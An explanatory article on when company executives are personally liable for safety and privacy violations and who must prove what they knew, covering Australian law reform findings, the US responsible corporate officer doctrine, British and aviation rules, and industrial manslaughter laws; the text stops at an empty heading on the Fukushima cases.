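# Personal liability of executives for safety and privacy violations, and who must prove what they knew

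## What is personal liability for executives, and why do companies usually pay instead?

Personal liability for executives is the legal responsibility of directors and senior managers, as individuals, for wrongs connected with the company they run. A company is a legal person, separate from its owners and workers, so it can hold property, make contracts, sue, and break the law in its own name. When it breaks the law, the company is liable by default and pays with its own money. An executive is liable only if a further rule extends liability to the individual.

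What an executive can lose depends on the kind of liability. Civil liability is to the people harmed, and the executive usually owes them damages, which is money to compensate them. Regulatory liability is to the state but isn't criminal. A regulator, or a court at a regulator's request, can fine a person, ban them from running companies or, in some industries, make their employer cut their pay. (Australia calls the court-ordered fine a civil penalty.) Criminal liability brings a conviction, with a fine and possibly prison. Unlike the other penalties, a ban or a prison sentence is something a company cannot take on for an executive.

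Most serious crimes have a fault element, a state of mind that the prosecution must prove alongside the act. Intent and knowledge are the most demanding fault elements. Recklessness means taking a known, unjustified risk. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person would, even without being aware of the risk. Some regulatory offences, called strict liability offences, have no fault element, though the statute may still allow a defence, such as having taken reasonable precautions.

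Courts also need rules on how sure they must be and who must convince them. In a criminal trial, the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. In civil cases, including those for civil penalties, it is the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. The legal burden is the duty to persuade the court of a point, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. It normally rests on the side bringing the case. The evidential burden is lighter, because a party who bears it need only produce some evidence on a point, which the other side must then disprove. For instance, an accused who pleads self-defence usually has to point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then prove that the accused did not act in self-defence. Evidence of what an executive knew is very often missing, so the outcome can depend on who bears the legal burden.

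### Three routes to an individual

In a hypothetical case, an engineer reports a serious danger to a vice-president, who shelves the report. The chief executive sees a summary that doesn't mention the danger. Later, what the engineer warned about happens and people get hurt.

The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) advises Australia's federal government on changing the law. Its *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020) groups the ways a court might hold either of these executives liable into three categories.

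Direct liability covers people who commit an offence themselves, such as falsifying the company's books, or who breach a duty that the law places on them personally, such as the duty of care and diligence that directors and officers owe under Australia's Corporations Act. The court need not find that the company broke the law, although regulators sometimes use a company's breach as a "stepping stone", arguing that an officer who exposed the company to it failed to take care. In the invented case, the chief executive might be directly liable if a careful person in that post would have asked for more than a summary. The vice-president might also be liable if a vice-president counts as an "officer". The statutory definition includes people who help make decisions affecting a substantial part of the business, and the head of one division in a very large group may not meet it.

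Accessorial liability is liability for knowingly helping, ordering or taking part in another's offence, in this case the company's. The prosecutor must first prove the company's offence, then prove that the individual knew its essential facts and meant to participate. A chief executive who never learned of the danger is not liable as an accessory. The vice-president did know of the danger, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that the vice-president knew the facts that make up the company's offence and intended to take part in it.

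Extended management liability makes officers liable because their company committed an offence, even if they did not commit it themselves or knowingly take part. Some statutes deem the officer guilty of the company's offence, while others create a separate offence of failing to prevent it. For example, Queensland's environmental protection law makes executive officers liable when the company offends, unless they took reasonable steps to ensure compliance or were not in a position to influence the conduct. Under such a rule, ignorance alone is not a defence for a chief executive. Extended management liability is the most disputed route to personal liability. In 2009, Australia's governments agreed on principles that limit its use in criminal law to cases with a compelling public reason, such as a risk of serious public harm.

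### Why the top is hard to reach

Large companies depend on delegation, which can leave nobody clearly in charge of what went wrong. Wayne Byres, then head of Australia's prudential regulator, described this problem to the country's royal commission on banking misconduct, which reported in 2019. He said boards had been unsure how to penalise anyone, because they could not tell who had been in charge of what.

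Knowledge is scattered in the same way. The engineer understands the danger but may know nothing of the decisions that turned it into an offence. The vice-president has read the report and perhaps thought it overblown. Whoever wrote the summary may never have seen it. Together they know everything a prosecutor would need to prove a guilty mind, but possibly none of them knows enough alone. Often this happens simply because the company is large. The law firm Allens told the ALRC that complex reporting lines more likely reflect an organisation's scale than a wish to shield its executives. But the result is still convenient for executives who would rather not know. Brandon Garrett, an American law professor quoted by the ALRC, writes that a large corporation offers "a lot of sand for ostriches to bury their heads in".

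Bad news also gets lost on its way to executives, because someone has to cut a hundred reports down to a page. If the page omits a danger, it doesn't show whether an assistant ran out of room or the chief executive had made it known that such news was unwelcome. The evidence that would show which happened (drafts, messages, the memory of whoever did the cutting) is inside the company.

Getting evidence out of a company is slow. The ALRC's *Individual Liability for Corporate Misconduct* (2020), an update on the same inquiry, describes investigations involving millions of documents, most of them held by the party under suspicion. Companies and individuals claim legal privilege, the confidentiality of communications with lawyers, over everything on a seized device, and the resulting disputes can last years. The law also restricts how information that regulators compelled people to hand over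 can be used in criminal trials. Individuals facing a civil penalty can claim a privilege against providing information that would expose them to it, and they tend to fight very hard.

A corporate payment avoids most of this. Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite, two Australian scholars of corporate crime, observe that enforcement can easily stop there because paying is the cheapest or most self-protective course for the company. British prosecutors can suspend a case against a company in return for a penalty and reforms, and one stated hope was that such deals would help them prosecute the individuals involved. The seven deals concluded by early 2020 had led to no convictions of individuals. The cost of a corporate fine also passes to shareholders, employees and customers, some of whom arrived after the offence. Corporate liability still has a place, because some wrongs belong to the organisation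 more than to anyone in it, and the company is usually the one with money to compensate victims. The ALRC says it should supplement individual liability rather than replace it.

An executive who is found liable may still pay little. A company can indemnify its officers, which means promising to cover their liabilities, or buy them directors' and officers' insurance. Australia's Corporations Act forbids companies to indemnify officers against civil penalties and restricts what they may pay towards legal costs. But according to the ALRC, insurance policies can usually cover civil penalties. They exclude fraud, dishonesty, criminal acts and deliberate breaches, though insurers normally waive the exclusion for a person who had no involvement in the conduct and no knowledge of it. Insurance therefore weakens the threat of liability most for the people whom rules with no fault element are meant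 to reach. In the invented case, the chief executive, found liable under such a rule, might have cover, while the vice-president might not.

### The Australian count

The ALRC tried to measure the result in its March 2020 update. It gathered the civil and criminal court actions that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices company law and financial services, and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had publicly reported between January 2017 and January 2020. It sorted the companies into four sizes by revenue, assets, staff and market value, and separated out cases of private wrongdoing, such as fraud for personal gain. The "largest" and "very large" groups had the same criteria except for staffing, where the thresholds were 4,000 and 100 employees respectively. The final report, a month later, extended the period to cover January 2015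 to March 2020.

| Size of company | Proceedings, 2017–20 | Company alone | Directors or senior managers, for corporate misconduct | Proceedings, 2015–20 | Company alone | Directors or senior managers, for corporate misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 118 | 29 (25%) | 61 (52%) | 174 | 33 (19%) | 102 (59%) |
| Large | 29 | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) | 45 | 15 (33%) | 21 (47%) |
| Very large | 26 | 13 (50%) | 12 (46%) | 25 | 10 (40%) | 12 (48%) |
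| Largest | 78 | 55 (71%) | 10 (13%) | 109 | 74 (68%) | 12 (11%) |

In the March count, regulators pursued senior people in about half of the cases at every size of company except the largest, where the share was 13%. Six of the ten cases against senior people at the largest companies concerned cartels, and without those six the share is 5%. The ALRC concluded that there was an "accountability gap" at the top of the biggest firms. In the longer count, courts found a director or senior manager of a company in the largest category liable for corporate misconduct in only five proceedings.

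These numbers show whom regulators took to court but don't measure who deserved it. The director of a small firm often is, in effect, the company, and so knows about whatever it does. Small firms also go bust, which leaves the director as the only defendant worth suing. A high rate among small firms is therefore unsurprising, and nobody knows what the right rate is for large ones. The data also leave out the 350 to 400 minor prosecutions that an ASIC team brings against small businesses each year, and some cases against big firms, which can run for a long time, were still undecided. The classification of cases also changed between the two versions. The March paper lists 11 proceedings against junior staff or agents at the largest companies over three years, while the April report lists only six over five years.

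The gap remains when ASIC's cases are counted alone. This check matters because the ACCC brought more than half of the largest-firm cases in the longer count and seldom pursued individuals at any company that was not small, which could have skewed the combined figures. In ASIC's cases, senior people faced allegations of corporate misconduct in 74 of 121 cases at small companies, 11 of 16 at very large ones and 7 of 52 at the largest. The steep drop comes where headcount jumps, which is roughly what one would expect if scattered knowledge were the obstacle. However, there were only 16 cases at very large companies. Neither agency is Australia's workplace safety or privacy regulator, so applying the finding to those fields takes some inference.

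Of the 82 ASIC proceedings in the count in which a court found a director or senior manager liable, 74 involved direct liability. The ACCC, whose statutes lack the personal duties found in company law, relied on accessorial liability in 19 of its 21 such proceedings, and 17 of those concerned small companies. None of the findings rested on extended management liability, but the statutes that these two agencies enforce contain few or no provisions for it, so this is little evidence of whether it would work.

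Some people who made submissions to the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) blamed timid regulators for the small number of court cases against executives, and the ALRC saw some merit in that view. Regulators and lawyers replied that they do investigate many senior people, but that problems of proof and procedure mean few of these investigations lead anywhere. Another possible explanation is what the American law professor Samuel Buell calls the responsibility gap, where senior managers may bear serious blame for a corporate crime without having committed an offence themselves. Each of these explanations would result in few court cases, so the number of cases can't show which is correct.

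The ALRC had earlier proposed to make officers prove that they took reasonable measures, but withdrew the idea after most submissions opposed it. It instead asked the government, in a March 2020 paper, to commission a wide-ranging review of individual accountability by December 2025. In its final report a month later, it changed the deadline to within five years of the start of the Financial Accountability Regime, a law then in preparation that makes financial firms name the executive responsible for each part of the business. The regime has applied to banks since March 2024, so the review is due by about 2029.

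The review does not appear to have begun. It is not among the inquiries in the ALRC's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026), and the ALRC's July 2026 newsletter (2026) describes work on native title, surrogacy and human tissue. The government could give the review to another body. For ASIC's more recent results, Gilbert + Tobin's *On the pulse*, a law firm's bulletin, lists 17 new criminal convictions of individuals in a reporting period in 2025, up 31% on a year earlier, but does not give the size of their companies.

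Regulators have meanwhile begun to reduce the requirements of the regime that the review was meant to assess. Under changes announced in June 2026, the charts that firms file to show who is accountable for what will no longer need to include the people who report directly to each accountable executive (Regulation Tomorrow, *ASIC and APRA announce FAR changes to reduce administrative burden*, 2026).

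## When can an executive be convicted for what others in the company did?

Criminal law does not normally punish an executive who neither took part in an offence nor knew of it, but American food and drug law makes an exception. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an officer who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation, without proof that the officer took part in it or knew about it. Lawyers often call this form of extended management liability the Park doctrine, after a 1975 judgment.

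The responsible corporate officer doctrine grew out of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The Act prohibits sending "adulterated" products (contaminated, substandard or stored in filth) or "misbranded" ones (wrongly labelled) across state lines, or causing them to be sent. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour, a less serious crime than a felony, with up to a year in prison. The text does not require proof of intent, knowledge or negligence for this offence. It becomes a felony, with up to three years in prison, if the accused meant to defraud or mislead, or already has a conviction under the Act. The penalties apply to "any person" who commits these offences, but the provisions do not mention company officers, so the courts had to decide whether the phrase included them.

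### Dotterweich, Park and DeCoster

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, a New York firm that bought drugs from manufacturers, repackaged them and posted them to doctors. Two bottles the firm sent out of state led to his prosecution. One held laxative tablets whose label listed strychnine, an ingredient no longer in the official formula, and the other held digitalis, a heart medicine, at less than half the stated strength. According to the Second Circuit's appeal judgment, *United States v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co* (1942), Dotterweich had no personal connection with either shipment and had only given staff general instructions to fill doctors' orders. The jury could not agree about the company but found him guilty on three counts. The judge fined him $500 on each, suspended payment of two of the fines, and put him on probation for 60 days.

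The appeals court threw out the conviction. Most of its judges found nothing in the Act that distinguished a general manager from a shipping clerk, and thought it too harsh to convict every clerk who innocently packed a bad bottle. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that everyone with "a responsible share" in the unlawful shipment commits the offence, even if they were unaware of any wrongdoing. In his view, someone had to bear the risk of a bad product, and Congress had placed it on people who could at least find out what was wrong instead of on a public that could not. He refused to define who has a responsible share, and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

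Justice Frank Murphy, writing for the four dissenters, answered that guilt is personal and that Congress must make plain whom a criminal statute covers. He had good evidence, because Congress had deleted a clause in early drafts of the Act that made officers liable if they had authorised, ordered or done the unlawful acts. Even that clause would probably not have covered Dotterweich, because the Senate committee responsible for it did not mean to punish officers who gave lawful instructions that their staff then carried out unlawfully.

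The doctrine takes its common name from the case of John Park, president of a much larger company. Acme Markets was a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Park about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found droppings and gnawed food in the Baltimore warehouse too, and in January 1972 the agency wrote to him again. Park consulted his vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. Inspectors returned in March and found improvements, but also more food contaminated by rodents.

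Prosecutors brought four counts over the first Baltimore inspection and a fifth over the second. Acme pleaded guilty, while Park stood trial. There was no evidence that he had known about the problems in Baltimore before the first inspection. By the second, he knew about them and had left the matter to people he described as dependable. The jury convicted him on every count, and the judge fined him $250, or $50 per count.

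An appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury to look for any "wrongful action" by Park. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, in *United States v. Park* (1975). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that officers with authority over such products have a duty to seek out and remedy violations and, "primarily", a duty to set up measures that prevent them. An executive can be convicted for failing to use the authority that comes with the job, but not for the job title alone. The 1970 letter undercut Park's claim that he had been entitled to rely on his staff. With one exception, the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities, so he already had notice that the system did not work.

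Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting with two colleagues, accepted that an officer could be guilty for lack of care. "This is the language of negligence, and I agree with it," he wrote. But he objected that nobody had told the jury to apply that standard. The trial judge had asked jurors whether Park had a "responsible relationship" to the situation and had declined to define the phrase. Stewart thought this amounted to telling them to convict Park if they thought he was guilty. Park's fine was trivial, but another defendant convicted under the same instruction could go to prison for a year.

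That issue arose in the case of Austin "Jack" DeCoster and his son Peter. Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa producer with five million laying hens, and Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006, some tests of their hens and barns were positive for salmonella, and the positives became more frequent. The company tested its eggs only once before July 2010, with a negative result. It hired consultants in 2009, but their measures either failed or were never properly carried out. In 2010, contaminated eggs made an estimated 56,000 Americans ill. FDA inspectors found live rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters in one building.

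The DeCosters pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as responsible corporate officers. The prosecution accepted that neither they nor anyone else it had identified at Quality Egg had known that the eggs on sale were contaminated. The district judge nonetheless sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. He found that they had ignored the positive tests of the barns and knew that employees had deceived and bribed government inspectors.

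In *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the prison terms two to one. Judge Diana Murphy reasoned that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the violation, not for their employees' acts, and that a three-month sentence was short enough to be constitutional. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed only because the district court had found the two men negligent, and added that *Park* always requires negligence. Judge Arlen Beam, dissenting, found no precedent for imprisoning people without some measure of a guilty mind. He noted that Quality Egg had no legal duty to follow the FDA's egg safety rule until July 2010, only weeks before the recall.

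Despite their split vote, all three judges appeared to think it unconstitutional to imprison an officer purely for what a subordinate had done, as the FDA Law Blog's *The Biggest Park Doctrine Ruling in Over 40 Years?* (2016) pointed out. They disagreed about whether that had happened in this case. The full Eighth Circuit declined to rehear the appeal, though three of its judges would have done so, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in May 2017.

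### What the prosecution has to prove

The prosecution must first prove the violation, for example that contaminated food was on sale. It must then prove that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that the officer failed to do so. It does not have to prove that the officer knew about the violation, intended it or took part in it.

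It is less clear whether a conviction requires negligence. Burger wrote of "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", which sounds stricter than ordinary care, but he also wrote that a responsible relationship implies some measure of blame. Stewart and Gruender both took him to mean negligence. Gross negligence is certainly not required. The Senate voted in 1948 to limit the offence to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but the change was dropped in negotiations with the House. Whether ordinary negligence is required matters most to an officer who took sensible precautions that failed anyway. That officer is innocent if it is, but may have to rely on the defence of powerlessness if the offence is one of strict liability.

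This defence exists because, as Burger put it, the Act does not require "that which is objectively impossible". An officer who claims to have been powerless to prevent or correct the violation bears only an evidential burden. The prosecution keeps the legal burden and must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had that power. *Park* is explicit that this is not a reverse burden, although the Eighth Circuit's shorter version in *DeCoster*, that an officer escapes liability "by showing" powerlessness, could be mistaken for one.

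It is unclear how much evidence an executive needs to raise powerlessness as a defense. Park's lawyers never asked the judge to instruct the jury on powerlessness, so the Supreme Court did not decide whether his testimony about delegation would have justified that instruction. Burger did write that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, it did not follow that Park could do nothing about basic hygiene in 16 warehouses. This suggests that being busy or remote from the problem is weak support for the defense.

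Suppose the company in the example case makes food or medical devices, so that the doctrine applies, and the danger in the engineer's report led to a violation of the Act. The chief executive's ignorance is no defence. The incomplete summary does not by itself show that the chief executive was powerless, since a chief executive can usually demand better summaries. In the DeCoster litigation, according to the law firm Venable (2017), the government defended the doctrine by arguing that it gives executives a "robust incentive" to look for unlawful activity instead of insulating themselves from it. But if conviction requires negligence, the chief executive could fairly argue that the reporting system had always worked before. An earlier warning that it did not work, like Park's letter about Philadelphia, would largely defeat that argument.

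A vice-president who ran the product line is in a worse position, having had both the authority to act and a report explaining why action was necessary. The best defence would be that the vice-president could only recommend a production halt or a recall, not order one, but that would not explain why the vice-president shelved the report. If the aim was to mislead customers or the FDA, the offence could become a felony. The engineer, who had no authority and did pass on the warning, faces little risk of conviction under the doctrine.

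### Convictions that rested on what the leader knew

Most long sentences for executives have come from cases in which prosecutors proved a guilty mind. Stewart Parnell was the chief executive of Peanut Corporation of America, whose peanut products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009. Health officials counted 714 illnesses and linked nine deaths to it. Prosecutors did not need to rely on Parnell's position, because they could show jurors emails in which he pressed staff to ship products before test results had arrived. They also presented evidence that the company had sent customers certificates declaring products free of salmonella when the products were untested or had tested positive. In 2014 a federal jury in Georgia convicted him of felonies including conspiracy, fraud, selling adulterated food with intent to defraud or mislead, and obstruction of justice. The judge sentenced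 him to 28 years.

Parnell and the DeCosters sold food contaminated with the same kind of bacteria, and the DeCosters' outbreak made far more people ill, by the official estimate. Parnell was sentenced to 28 years and the DeCosters to three months, mainly because prosecutors could prove deception by Parnell and therefore charge him with fraud.

Proof of a guilty mind does not guarantee a long sentence, though. Donald Blankenship ran Massey Energy, the coal company whose Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia exploded in April 2010, killing 29 miners. He received daily reports of safety violations inspectors found at Massey's mines. Prosecutors argued that he preferred to pay the fines and keep producing coal because complying would have cost more. In December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, but acquitted him of felony charges that included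 lying to investors. The judge fined him $250,000 and sentenced him to a year in prison, the maximum term because the law treated a conspiracy to break these standards as a misdemeanour.

Prosecutors did not have to prove that Blankenship had caused the explosion or wanted miners to be in danger. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit accepted that reckless disregard for whether the mine was breaking the safety standards could be enough to show that he acted "wilfully". This is somewhat broader than requiring actual knowledge, but prosecutors still needed evidence of his state of mind, which they had in the daily reports.

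A prosecutor in the example case would have no such evidence against the chief executive. The summary did not mention the danger, and carelessness about what a summary leaves out is not recklessness. The case would change if an assistant testified that the chief executive had told people to leave bad news out of the summary. The vice-president read the report, which helps the prosecution, but prosecutors would still have to show that the vice-president understood that the company was breaking the law, or was reckless about it, and let it continue. A margin note calling the engineer alarmist might help the defence, unless there was also an email about what a recall would cost.

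### Consent, connivance or neglect

In British workplace safety law, section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes an officer guilty of the company's offence if the officer consented to it or connived in it, or if it is attributable to the officer's neglect. The prosecution must prove both the company's offence and one of these links to the officer. Since 2009 the maximum penalty for most such offences has been two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

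Consent means knowing the facts that make up the offence and agreeing to carry on regardless. Connivance means being well aware of what is going on and letting it happen without openly agreeing to it. Neglect does not require knowledge. In *R v P Ltd* (2007), the Court of Appeal for England and Wales held that an officer can be guilty of neglect if the circumstances should have prompted them to check that proper safety procedures were in place. The prosecution must also connect the neglect to the offence, because the offence has to be "attributable" to it.

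This can look very close to the American doctrine, especially if *Park* requires negligence. In *R v Chargot* (2008), Lord Hope said in the House of Lords that connivance or neglect may be easy to infer where the danger arose under an officer's direction or control. But an American prosecutor can make out a basic case by showing that the executive had authority and failed to prevent the violation, and it is then up to the accused to raise the claim that they were powerless to prevent it. Under section 37, the prosecutor must persuade the jury that the officer fell short in some way, without the accused having to raise anything.

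Section 37 covers only directors, managers, company secretaries and "similar" officers, and the courts read "manager" narrowly. In *R v Boal* (1992), a case on the same words in fire safety law, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a bookshop's assistant general manager because he ran the shop from day to day but did not decide company policy. A vice-president in charge of one division of a large group might escape section 37 for the same reason, although employees have a separate duty under the Act to take reasonable care for other people's safety. A vice-president senior enough to be covered would be at serious risk of conviction, because shelving the report looks like neglect at least, and like consent if the vice-president understood the danger and chose to continue.

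The chief executive's liability depends on whether they had some reason to ask questions. If a normally reliable team's summary reports no problems, that probably isn't a reason, but a run of near misses would be, as would a summary that had suddenly stopped mentioning a known problem.

### How often prosecutors use the US doctrine

Lawyers disagree about how often prosecutors use the *Park* doctrine. In 2020 the law firm Ropes & Gray called it "rarely used" in *CEO Sentenced to Six Months in Prison After Park Doctrine Plea*, and the food-safety lawyer Bill Marler calls it "seldom used" in *why would you ever risk being a Food Company CEO?*. But Hogan Lovells' *White House Issues Executive Order Limiting Criminal Enforcement of Regulatory Offenses* describes such prosecutions as regular over the past decade. They disagree partly because the misdemeanour charge can look the same on paper whether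 the officer took part in the violation or only had authority over it, so the total depends on which cases are counted.

Cases against executives who knew nothing of the violation seem to be rare. Venable told its clients in 2017 that they should be surprised to see one. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Intensifies Pressure Against Corporate Executives in Off-Label Marketing Arena* (2007) explained that the FDA had in practice pursued only executives who had received a warning from the agency or otherwise knew of the violation. The FDA does not require knowledge or participation to recommend a misdemeanour charge, but it considers both, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Recent Sentencing of Corporate Executives for FDCA Violations*.

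The doctrine has still sent some well-known executives to prison. Four former executives of Synthes, a medical-device company, pleaded guilty over illegal tests of a bone cement. Three patients treated with it had died during surgery. In November 2011 three of the executives were sentenced to five to nine months in prison, Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011) reported, although they had not admitted in their pleas to knowingly breaking the law. In 2020 Shaun Thaxter, the former chief executive of Indivior, got six months over the marketing of an opioid-based addiction treatment. The doctrine's main use may be in cases like these, where prosecutors suspect that executives knew more than can be proved, or where both sides prefer a misdemeanour plea to a felony trial.

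Since 2025, federal policy has moved against strict criminal liability. In an executive order of 9 May 2025, published by the White House as *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, President Trump declared strict liability offences "generally disfavored" and told agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. Under the order, prosecutions for breaking regulations should focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful. The order does not change the underlying law, as the law firm Sidley noted in its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025). *Dotterweich* and *Park* interpret an Act of Congress, which a president cannot amend. Latham & Watkins (2025) thought the order's practical effects might be limited.

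Officials have nonetheless begun to act on the order. In May 2026 HHS, the federal health department that includes the FDA, listed seven strict liability offences among the FDA's regulations and promised to evaluate alternatives "where appropriate". The Justice Department has also dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, which coordinated food and drug prosecutions. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) warned that the offices taking over may have less experience with this law, and that the order could significantly reduce criminal enforcement if officials follow it as written.

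Prosecutors still charge individuals, but the prominent cases rest on what the executives knew. In March 2025 the former chief executive and chief operating officer of Magellan Diagnostics, whose faulty devices understated the amount of lead in patients' blood, pleaded guilty to felonies involving intent to defraud and mislead. The chief executive received a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, and the chief operating officer received nine months and a $20,000 fine. *United States v. Winslow*, a commentary by the former FDA lawyer Steven Johnson, presents the case as an application of *Park*, but prosecutors who can prove intent don't need that doctrine. In March 2026 a former executive of ExThera Medical admitted concealing patient deaths from the FDA, as Cooley's *DOJ Targets Failure to Report Adverse Events* (2026) describes.

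A plea from October 2026 is harder to classify. Gary Becker, who owned and ran the Florida company ScriptSourcing, pleaded guilty to causing the shipment of misbranded drugs, according to the Justice Department's *ScriptSourcing and CEO Plead Guilty, Others Indicted* (2026). Even if prosecutors relied on his position, his role was very different from that of the president of a chain with 874 shops.

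## How do industries with strict safety rules hold their leaders to account?

Under the American food and drug doctrine, a jury decides who was responsible only after something has gone wrong. Other industries with strict safety rules settle more of this in advance, by requiring companies to name a responsible manager or by listing every senior officer's duties. Named managers face less legal risk than their title suggests, and the longest possible prison terms come from laws that don't require companies to name anyone.

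### Aviation: the accountable manager and just culture

An airline or aircraft repair firm in the European Union must appoint an accountable manager before it can operate. This person must have the authority to ensure that the company can pay for everything the safety rules require and that it does the work, so a safety director who has to ask someone else for the budget would not qualify.

At a repair firm, the accountable manager signs a statement that the firm will always follow the regulations and its own manual, which the regulator has approved. If the manager is not the chief executive, the chief executive must countersign. American rules require a similar "accountable executive", who controls the money and staff for the company's operations and signs its safety policy. Those rules covered airlines for years before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended them to aircraft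 manufacturers in 2024.

The signature does not make the manager guilty of whatever goes wrong later. The regulator's main sanction is to restrict or withdraw the company's approval. To punish the manager personally, prosecutors usually have to prove fault under ordinary criminal law. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, American prosecutors charged only one individual, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. In the example case, a signed statement would make it hard for the chief executive to argue that safety was someone else's job, but it would not show that the chief executive knew of the danger.

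Aviation safety also depends on people admitting mistakes that nobody else may have noticed, such as nearly lining up with the wrong runway. To encourage this, the industry has adopted "just culture", which a 2014 EU regulation defines as a culture that does not punish people for errors in keeping with their training and experience, but does not tolerate "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts".

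Under that regulation, pilots, controllers, engineers and other staff must report certain kinds of incident within 72 hours. Employers may not penalise them for what they report, and governments should not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only from the report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. National criminal law also overrides it, so staff who report an incident could still be prosecuted.

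In the United States, NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, the FAA, has collected safety reports since 1976. NASA removes the names and has no power to punish pilots. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person sent NASA a report within ten days, unless there was an accident or a crime. Rules like these would protect the engineer in the example case but would do little for a vice-president who understood the report and set it aside.

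### Australian workplaces: the duty of due diligence

Australia's model work health and safety law, which every state and territory except Victoria has adopted, requires company officers to exercise due diligence. They must take reasonable steps to keep up to date on safety, understand the hazards of the business, and make sure it has the resources and procedures to control them. They must also make sure the company has a process for receiving reports of hazards and responding in good time, and verify that people use it.

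The prosecution must prove that the officer breached their duty. The ALRC notes that a company's offence may be evidence of an officer's breach but does not create a presumption of one. An officer who merely failed to take reasonable steps faces a fine. A prison sentence requires recklessness or, in several jurisdictions, gross negligence. The maximum term was five years in the original model law, and some places have since set longer ones.

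This duty is easier to apply to the chief executive in the example case than most criminal offences are, because the prosecution would not have to show that the chief executive knew about the danger. It could ask what normally happened to engineers' reports, and whether anyone checked what a vice-president did with them. If reports went to one person and nobody followed them up, the incomplete summary becomes evidence of the breach rather than an excuse.

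New Zealand has a nearly identical duty, and a court there applied it to the head of a large organisation. Tony Gibson was chief executive of Ports of Auckland when a falling container killed a dock worker, Pala'amo Kalati, in 2020. Gibson was not there and had given no order that caused the death. In November 2024 a district court judge convicted him of failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the port kept workers clear of operating cranes, and later fined him NZ$130,000. The port had rules about keeping clear of cranes, but the judge found that it had not properly monitored whether night-shift crews followed them.

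An officer who delegates safety work can still avoid liability. Earlier in 2024, a New South Wales court convicted the transport company Miller Logistics over a workplace accident but acquitted its director, Mitchell Doble. He had put competent managers in charge of safety and received regular information from them. The two cases suggest that officers can rely on other people if they have some way of finding out when those people fail.

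### Mines, and industrial manslaughter

Mine safety laws go further. The ALRC describes schemes that require officers generally to exercise due diligence and also make the company formally identify the executives and other staff responsible for particular areas. Those people have their own duties and can be prosecuted for breaching them.

In Queensland, for example, every coal mine must have a site senior executive, the most senior person at or near the mine who is responsible for it. This person must pass an assessment of their knowledge of mine safety law. They must keep risk at an acceptable level and set up the mine's safety management system. If charged with failing to do so, they can use a defence in the mining Act, but they must prove it. If a regulation covers the risk, they must show that they followed it. If a recognised standard covers the risk, they must show that they followed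 it or did something at least as good. If neither exists, they must show that they took reasonable precautions and proper care. This reverse burden falls on someone who accepted a post whose duties the law had already set out.

The site senior executive normally works at the mine and may be several levels below the group's chief executive. Naming someone to this role doesn't by itself bring liability closer to the group's top executives, so Queensland has a separate due diligence duty for the officers of mining companies.

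Industrial manslaughter laws carry much heavier penalties. They punish companies, and usually their senior officers, for causing a worker's death through serious negligence or, in some places, recklessness. The Australian Capital Territory passed the first one in 2003, and Queensland followed in 2017. By the end of 2024, Australia's federal government and every state and territory had one. The maximum sentence for an individual is 20 years in Queensland, Western Australia, South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory, 21 in Tasmania, 25 in Victoria and New South Wales and under federal law, and life in the Northern Territory. South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since 2022, targets chief executives even more directly.

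The early Australian convictions show a different kind of defendant from the one that these maximum terms bring to mind:

- In 2020 a Queensland court fined the scrap business Brisbane Auto Recycling A$3 million after a reversing forklift killed a worker. Its two directors pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of reckless conduct and received suspended sentences of ten months.
- In 2022 Jeffrey Owen, who ran a small electrical repair business in Queensland, became the first individual convicted of industrial manslaughter in the state. He had been using a forklift to unload a generator, which fell and killed a man who was helping him. The judge sentenced him to five years, suspended after 18 months.
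- In 2024 a Victorian stonemasonry company, LH Holding Management, pleaded guilty to workplace manslaughter after a forklift tipped over and crushed a subcontractor. Its director, Laith Hanna, had been driving. He pleaded guilty to a lesser officer's offence and received a two-year community order with unpaid work.

Owen and Hanna were each operating the machine, so prosecutors did not have to trace a decision through layers of management. That is the hard part of prosecuting the head of a large company. A maximum sentence of 20 or 25 years does not make it easier, because prosecutors must still prove that the executive's own negligence caused the death.

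### The Fukushima cases

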